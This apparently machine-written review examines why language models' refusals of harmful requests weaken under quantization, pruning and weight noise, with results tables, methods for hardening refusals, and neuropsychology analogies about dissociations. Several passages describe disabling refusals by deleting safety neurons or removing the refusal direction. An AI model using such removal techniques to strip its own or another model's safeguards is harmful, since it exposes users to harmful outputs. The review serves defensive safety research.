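The next table shows accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The comparison method, OSTQuant, uses the same kind of adjustments without the second term.

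| Model | Base, 16 bits | Tuned, 16 bits | OSTQuant, 4 bits | Contrastive loss, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3% | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.9% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the new loss function recovered about half of the accuracy that OSTQuant had lost. The model's perplexity was slightly worse, at 8.41 compared with 8.29, and its average score on eleven general tasks was about the same. The gain may be partly due to selection, because Wee and colleagues reported the best setting as their main result. SafetyBench accuracy moved between 58.1% and 60.1% without a steady trend as they varied the weight on the second term from 0.1 to 1.

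The improvement shows that the compression objective can matter even when the calibration text stays the same. It also counts against the strongest version of the calibration explanation, because encyclopedia articles contain almost no refusals, yet differences between the base and tuned models on those articles were enough to preserve more of the safety score. SafetyBench doesn't test refusals, but the researchers also report that their Qwen2-7B copy resisted harmful AdvBench prompts better than the alternatives.

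Calibration made no visible difference in one of the unlearning experiments. After gradient-ascent unlearning, the score for reciting news articles rose to 33.7 with AWQ, 33.2 with GPTQ and 33.8 with round-to-nearest, which uses no calibration text. Missing calibration examples therefore can't be the main reason the forgotten text came back.

Researchers could test the calibration explanation for refusals by running GPTQ on one model three times, calibrating once on web pages, once on ordinary conversations and once on refused requests, with the same number of tokens each time. The ordinary conversations would help separate the effect of refusals from that of the chat format. If the explanation is right, the copy calibrated on refused requests should keep more refusals than the other two, with similar scores on other skills.

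### Does spreading refusal over more neurons help?

A behaviour that depends on a few neurons has no backup if those neurons are damaged. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) introduces ABS-Align, a method intended to create such backups.

They first found the neurons whose activity differed most between closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. They then gave the model preference training with 1,000 safety examples and 1,000 others meant to preserve its general abilities. During training they switched off the safety neurons in stages, starting with the most important, so the model had to learn to refuse without them. At the end they switched the original neurons back on.

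The next table shows the models' StrongREJECT scores after the researchers either searched for safety neurons again and deleted them, or removed the refusal direction. Lower scores are safer. For neuron deletion, the score is based on the most harmful answer to each prompt over five rounds.

| Model | Neurons deleted, before → after ABS-Align | Refusal direction removed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
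| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

Gemma's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2% to 4%, and the other models' stayed the same or fell, so the models were not refusing everything. But the test had only 100 prompts, and the training data included 150 others from the same collection.

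Controls on Gemma separate the effect of switching off neurons from the effect of extra safety training. The same training with no neurons switched off reduced the neuron-deletion score from 0.71 to 0.52. Switching off random neurons during training reduced it to 0.50, and switching off all the safety neurons at the start reduced it to 0.38. The full method, which switches off safety neurons gradually, reduced it to 0.23. Extra training therefore accounts for about 40% of the improvement, and the gradual removal of safety neurons accounts for most of the rest.

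ABS-Align also made the models more resistant to attacks that change only the wording of a prompt. Across ten such attacks, Gemma's rate of harmful answers fell from 41.6% to 13.2%, so the training may have strengthened refusals in general as well as spreading them across more neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko don't directly measure how many neurons the new refusals depend on.

Spreading a behaviour across many neurons can protect it from the deletion of a few, but need not protect it from rounding or noise. Suppose four neurons each add 2 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses if the total is above 5. Deleting two of them cuts the total from 8 to 4, so the model no longer refuses. If 80 neurons each add 0.1 instead, deleting any two leaves a total of 7.8, so the model still refuses.

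Suppose each neuron's contribution has an independent random error of typical size 0.5. The total error is about 1.0 with four neurons but 4.5 with 80, so noise is more likely to end the refusal when the same total signal is spread over more neurons. Adding neurons helps against both kinds of damage only if it also makes the total signal strong enough. ABS-Align's results concern targeted deletion, and rounding the same models' weights would show whether the benefit extends to rounding errors.

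### Training a model to refuse under noise

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tried to make refusals robust to random damage by adding it during training. Ordinary training calculates the slope of the loss at the current weights. Their *zeroth-order* method instead measures the loss f after moving the weights θ a short distance β in a random direction v, and again after moving them the opposite way. It estimates the slope as

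g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v.

This reduces the average loss over the surrounding weights as well as at one point, which widens the basins that Peng and Chen's teams measured.

The researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by a short zeroth-order stage on the layers where damage weakened safety most. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that received harmful answers. Both kinds of noise are at the highest level the researchers tested after training.

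| Damage | Original model | After ordinary safety training | After zeroth-order stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary safety training. In the original model, 4-bit weights added 10.3 points to the rate of harmful answers. They added 2.3 points after ordinary training and 2.0 points after the zeroth-order stage. A model with stronger refusals may have wider margins, so the same rounding changes fewer decisions.

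The extra benefit of the zeroth-order stage is small on HarmBench. The percentages are consistent with 300 prompts, so the fall from 14.7% to 12.3% is seven answers, or about 0.8 standard errors. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the fall in the same setting was larger, from 25.0% to 17.7%, or about 2.2 standard errors. In a separate comparison, ten zeroth-order steps also gave a lower average rate of harmful answers than ten additional ordinary steps, so the improvement wasn't only due to longer training.

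The choice of layers may not matter much. When Liu and colleagues applied the zeroth-order stage without selecting layers, the rate of harmful answers with 4-bit weights fell to 6.7%, compared with 9.0% when they selected layers. At least in this setting, that contradicts their conclusion that targeting sensitive layers works best.

Their tests of the original model also compare rounding and noise more directly than most studies. With 4-bit weights, perplexity rose from 8.3 to 9.0 and harmful answers rose to 21.0%. With the lightest weight noise, perplexity rose to 10.4, but harmful answers reached only 14.7%. Average accuracy on eleven general tasks was about 65% in both cases. The gap in harmful answers is about two standard errors and comes from one model, but it suggests that rounding can harm refusals in a way that equally damaging random noise does not. Coarse rounding steps in particular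 channels, or calibration text without refusals, could produce that difference, but thin margins alone wouldn't predict it.

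## What does the order of breakdown reveal about implementation?

The order in which behaviours fail can't establish that they use different machinery. If damage stops a model from refusing harmful requests but spares its arithmetic, both behaviours may still use the same machinery, with refusal needing more of it. Evidence for separate machinery is stronger if another kind of damage reverses the order, but small networks with no separate part for either task have also shown this reversal. Neuropsychologists, who use the effects of brain damage to work out how a healthy mind is organised, have argued about these inferences for decades.

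### One resource, two thresholds

When damage impairs one ability and spares another, psychologists call the result a *single dissociation*. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but can't run. Both activities use the knee, but running demands more of it.

Suppose multiplying and naming capital cities rely on the same 100 units in a network. Multiplying works as long as at least 80 units remain, and naming capitals works as long as at least 40 remain.

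| Units removed | Units left | Multiplication | Capital cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | Works | Works |
| 30 | 70 | Fails | Works |
| 70 | 30 | Fails | Fails |

Multiplication always fails first, even though no unit is dedicated to it. Most findings about which behaviour breaks first are single dissociations of this kind. Salim and colleagues' pruned 3B model, for example, lost most of its arithmetic ability before its instruction following declined much. This may only mean that arithmetic needs more of the resources the two abilities share.

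### Why opposite failures are stronger evidence

Under the simple account in the example above, no amount of damage could leave a network that multiplies but can't name capitals, so finding one would rule that account out. Together with a network that names capitals but can't multiply, it would form a *double dissociation*. Medler et al. (2005) describe the classic example. Broca's patients, with damage towards the front of the brain's left side, understood speech fairly normally but could not speak. Wernicke's patients, with damage further back, could speak but understood little.

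Some apparent double dissociations are still compatible with one shared resource. According to Bullinaria in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), two tasks can depend on the same resource in different ways, so that the amount left determines which task goes better. Li and colleagues' editing results could be an example. LLaMA-2-7B lost more of its knowledge than its arithmetic after 50 ROME edits, and more of its arithmetic than its knowledge after 100 MEMIT edits, but the MEMIT copy did better on both tests. A single resource could produce these results if, as the resource shrank, knowledge held up well at first and then collapsed, while arithmetic declined steadily.

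The stronger pattern is a *crossover*, in which each of the two damaged copies outscores the other on one task. A single resource can't produce a crossover if losing more of it never improves either score. Orgad and colleagues' double dissociation between refusing harmful requests and writing harmful answers is a crossover.

Both copies should also come from the same trained model. When Xu and colleagues rounded the key-value cache, Mistral-7B lost refusals while its perplexity barely changed, and Llama-3.1-8B did the reverse. The two models may already have worked differently before the rounding.

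### Reading networks with opposite deficits

In 1991, Hinton and Shallice built a small network to imitate *deep dyslexia*, a reading disorder in which brain damage leads people to read "river" as "ocean". The network, described in Plaut and Shallice's *Deep Dyslexia* (1993), learned the meanings of 40 short words. Its 28 letter units fed 40 intermediate units, which fed 68 meaning units, which represented features such as whether something flies or comes from a plant. Another 60 *clean-up* units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled a rough meaning towards that of a known word.

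Hinton and Shallice then removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights. They counted a response only if the resulting pattern was close to one word's meaning and clearly closer to it than to any other word's. Almost every kind of damage made the network confuse words with similar meanings, such as "cat" and "dog", and words with similar spellings, such as "cat" and "cot", more often than chance. A patient who makes both kinds of error therefore needn't have two separate injuries.

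A network's pattern of errors after damage can be an accident of training. After the researchers removed connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, the network still read 75% of food words correctly, compared with at most 34% in any other category. This looked like evidence of a part devoted to food, but the effect did not recur when they trained the same design from different random starting weights. Experiments on language models usually damage a single trained version of each model, so a surprising result there could have the same explanation.

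Plaut and Shallice next taught a similar network 20 concrete words and 20 abstract ones, in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". They gave the concrete words an average of 18.2 features of meaning and the abstract words 4.7, on the theory that concrete words have richer meanings. They also added an output stage that pronounced the words. The table shows average scores over 50 random lesions of each kind.

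| Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 50% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 43.5% | 56.4% |

This crossover resembles the contrast between two real patients. According to Bullinaria, one read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, while the other read 36% and 55%. Yet the network had no separate part for either type of word. Plaut and Shallice explain that concrete words have many features for the clean-up units to use, so reading them came to depend more on those units. The double dissociation reflected a real division between two pathways, but labelling them "concrete" and "abstract" would misdescribe what they did.

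Plaut examined individual lesions in a 1995 follow-up. As Malharin and colleagues summarise it, damage to the letter pathway mainly impaired abstract words and damage to the clean-up pathway mainly impaired concrete ones, but random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network with no intermediate or clean-up units. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed 10% to 80% of the connections in one of two places. Damage between letters and meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage among the meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more. The researchers set no minimum size for a deficit, so some of the exceptions could be slight differences from ordinary variation.

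Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism are just the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose two behaviours are equally fragile on average, but the gap between their scores varies across damaged copies with a standard deviation of five points. In about two of every 100 copies, the first behaviour will score more than ten points above the second, and in about two others it will score more than ten points below. Reporting only the most extreme copy in each direction would make this chance variation look like a double dissociation.

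### Can one distributed system produce a crossover?

Bullinaria showed that a crossover doesn't require two pathways. He trained networks with one layer of 100 hidden units on 200 items that followed a rule and 20 irregular ones, and varied how often the irregular items appeared. Training on the irregular items about 30 times as often roughly made up for their irregularity. The networks then lost mostly regular items under light damage and mostly irregular ones under heavy damage. Removing hidden units and removing connections had these effects at different rates, so carefully chosen amounts of each produced a crossover.

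Pruning and rounding could produce a crossover in a language model in the same way. In Zhang, Kwek and colleagues' tests, the Llama reasoning model scored slightly lower on MuSiQue with 3-bit GPTQ than with 50% pruning, but twice as high on AIME. The MuSiQue difference is too small to establish a crossover, and even a clear one wouldn't show that factual recall and mathematics use separate parts of the model.

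Bullinaria also warns about networks that are too small. In earlier work, he and Chater found convincing double dissociations in small networks that disappeared in larger ones, because in a small network one connection can dominate an output. Even large language models can have this problem, as super weights show.

### Parts that seem to have one job

Another way to infer structure is to delete parts one at a time and see which behaviours stop. Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this on a machine that engineers understand completely, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari console, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started.

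Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game needed and another didn't, which made some of them look specific to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders. Jonas and Kording expect that this apparent specialisation would not carry over to other games. They add that the lesions might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation.

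Researchers can make the same mistake when they test a model on refusal and a few standard benchmarks. A weight that affects only refusal in those tests might also contribute to behaviours nobody measured, such as declining invitations or correcting false assumptions.

Some researchers now study damaged language models as neuropsychologists study patients with brain damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), removing the attention keys from the first 13 layers of Gemma-3-1B, about 3.8 million weights, cut the average length of its replies by 89%. Removing a matched set of randomly chosen weights left the length unchanged, so the location of the damage mattered. But removing a much larger feed-forward component shortened replies by 96%. Since both lesions left the model producing very little text, we can't tell from reply length what either component normally does.

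*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that lesions can isolate circuits for functions such as grammatical fluency, but that the resulting language disorders overlap heavily. In mixture-of-experts models, removing an expert can affect only the tokens that the model sends to it, so *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) notes that narrow damage may partly reflect this routing instead of separate functions.

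### Where a fact sits and where editing works

If a behaviour depended on one place in a model, that place should be the best one to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this with facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. The developers of ROME, an editing method, chose which layer to edit using causal tracing. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's name so that the model loses the answer, then copies activations from an undisturbed run into a few layers at a time. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The layers that restore most of the lost probability supposedly carry the fact.

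Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and used ROME to replace each with a false answer, editing at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing located there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

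These figures leave little variation for tracing to explain, because the average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The other experiments are more convincing. Across four editing methods and five editing tasks, including erasing and strengthening facts, the choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

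Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up across many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They think tracing may still show where a fact travels through the model, which is a different question from where to edit. Their tests covered only short factual prompts and models with up to six billion weights.

Wang and Veitch (2025) extend this doubt beyond facts in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They adapted alignment training to find the best possible edit to a model's internal activity at a given location. In their example, optimised edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the whole model. They conclude that a successful local edit provides little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

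### Three explanations for fragile refusals

Chater concludes that double dissociation isn't a reliable general way to discover mental structure, but that even a single dissociation can challenge a specific model. For refusals, this means comparing explanations that make different predictions.

Suppose a model refuses when its score for refusing exceeds its score for complying by a margin m, and damage changes that margin by a random amount of typical size s. If the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, the probability that the model stops refusing is

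P = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a margin of 2 and a typical change of 1, the probability is 2.3%. Halving the margin or doubling the typical change raises it to 16%. Refusals could therefore be fragile because their margins are small or because damage moves them unusually far.

One explanation for the loss of refusal is that safety training adds a thin *gate*, a small mechanism that blocks abilities without changing them. Damage to the gate would shift the margins of many harmful requests together. Another is that refusal shares its machinery with other behaviours but has a *narrow margin*. A third is that refusal is generally no more fragile than other behaviours, and the losses are an *artefact* of a particular compression method or of the software used to test it.

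| Explanation | Random noise | Pruning | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Refusals on many topics rise or fall together | Refusals disappear if pruning removes the gate, but not if it removes as many weights elsewhere | Refusals fall in any format that distorts the gate |
| Narrow margin | The closest decisions change first, whether or not they concern harm | The closest decisions change first, in both directions | The closest decisions change first in every format |
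| Artefact | Refusals are no more fragile than other behaviours | Losses depend on the calibration text | Losses depend on the format, calibration text or software |

The noise results don't support the idea that refusal depends on an unusually fragile gate in most models. Refusal outlasted arithmetic in both models that Büchel and colleagues tested with chip noise. In two of the three models that Chen and colleagues tested, the basin for refusal was about as wide as the basin for MMLU. The third, Mistral, was an exception, so the fragility of refusal may differ between models.

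Büchel's results suggest that refusals move together. In each model, noise shifted refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in the same direction, and Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate on harmful prompts varied by about nine points between draws of the noise. If each answer changed independently, the rate on 200 harmful prompts would vary by at most 3.5 points. A gate could explain this, but so could a general shift towards or away from openings such as "I can't".

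The best evidence for a gate in pruned models is that Orgad and colleagues removed refusals while leaving the ability to write harmful answers intact. Ordinary pruning looks more like a problem of narrow margins. Li, Huang and colleagues' lightly pruned models gained about as many refusals as they lost, whereas a failing gate should mostly cause losses.

Narrow margins also fit Liu, Wu and colleagues' finding that extra safety training made refusals much less sensitive to 4-bit rounding. But narrow margins can't easily explain why Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-1B lost many refusals while the Q4_K_M copy lost almost none. The most plausible explanation is an artefact of the format, calibration text or software. If the format or calibration text is responsible, the compressed copy really does refuse less often, which is a danger to users.

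Narrow margins therefore best explain the small changes in both directions under mild damage, and artefacts best explain the largest losses. The evidence for a gate comes mainly from targeted removal, which shows that someone can disable refusal selectively but not that ordinary compression does so.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers could, for example, choose 200 harmful requests and 200 true-or-false questions on which the undamaged model's margins are equally wide, then give both sets to the same damaged copies. If the refusals still fail first, narrow margins can't be the whole reason.

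A second control is to damage random sets of weights that match the chosen ones in number, size and location, as Orgad and colleagues did. For edits, Wang and Veitch's result implies that researchers should optimise the random edits as thoroughly as the targeted one. Researchers should also repeat the comparison with noise, pruning and several rounding formats in the same software, and report every random draw instead of selected examples.

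The strongest test would predict the failures before damaging the model. Merullo and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing four tasks' activations with their losses, and Kadadekar's internal measures failed to identify the copies that lost refusals. For small amounts of weight noise, the margin formula gives a more precise prediction. If g is the gradient of a prompt's margin, meaning how fast the margin changes with each weight, noise with standard deviation σ changes the margin by a typical amount

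s ≈ σ‖g‖.

With σ = 0.001 and ‖g‖ = 1,000, s is 1, so a request with a margin of 2 has a 2.3% chance of no longer being refused. If ‖g‖ is 2,000, the chance is 16%. For rounding, researchers can estimate the change in the margin directly by multiplying each weight's rounding error by its gradient and summing the products. They could rank all the prompts this way and publish the ranking before testing the damaged copies.

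The gradients could also help distinguish a gate from narrow margins. If the gradients for different harmful requests point in nearly the same direction, those refusals depend on the same sensitive weights. Testing harmless prompts that also call for "I can't", such as a request for tomorrow's lottery numbers, would show whether those weights respond to harm or only produce the wording of a refusal.
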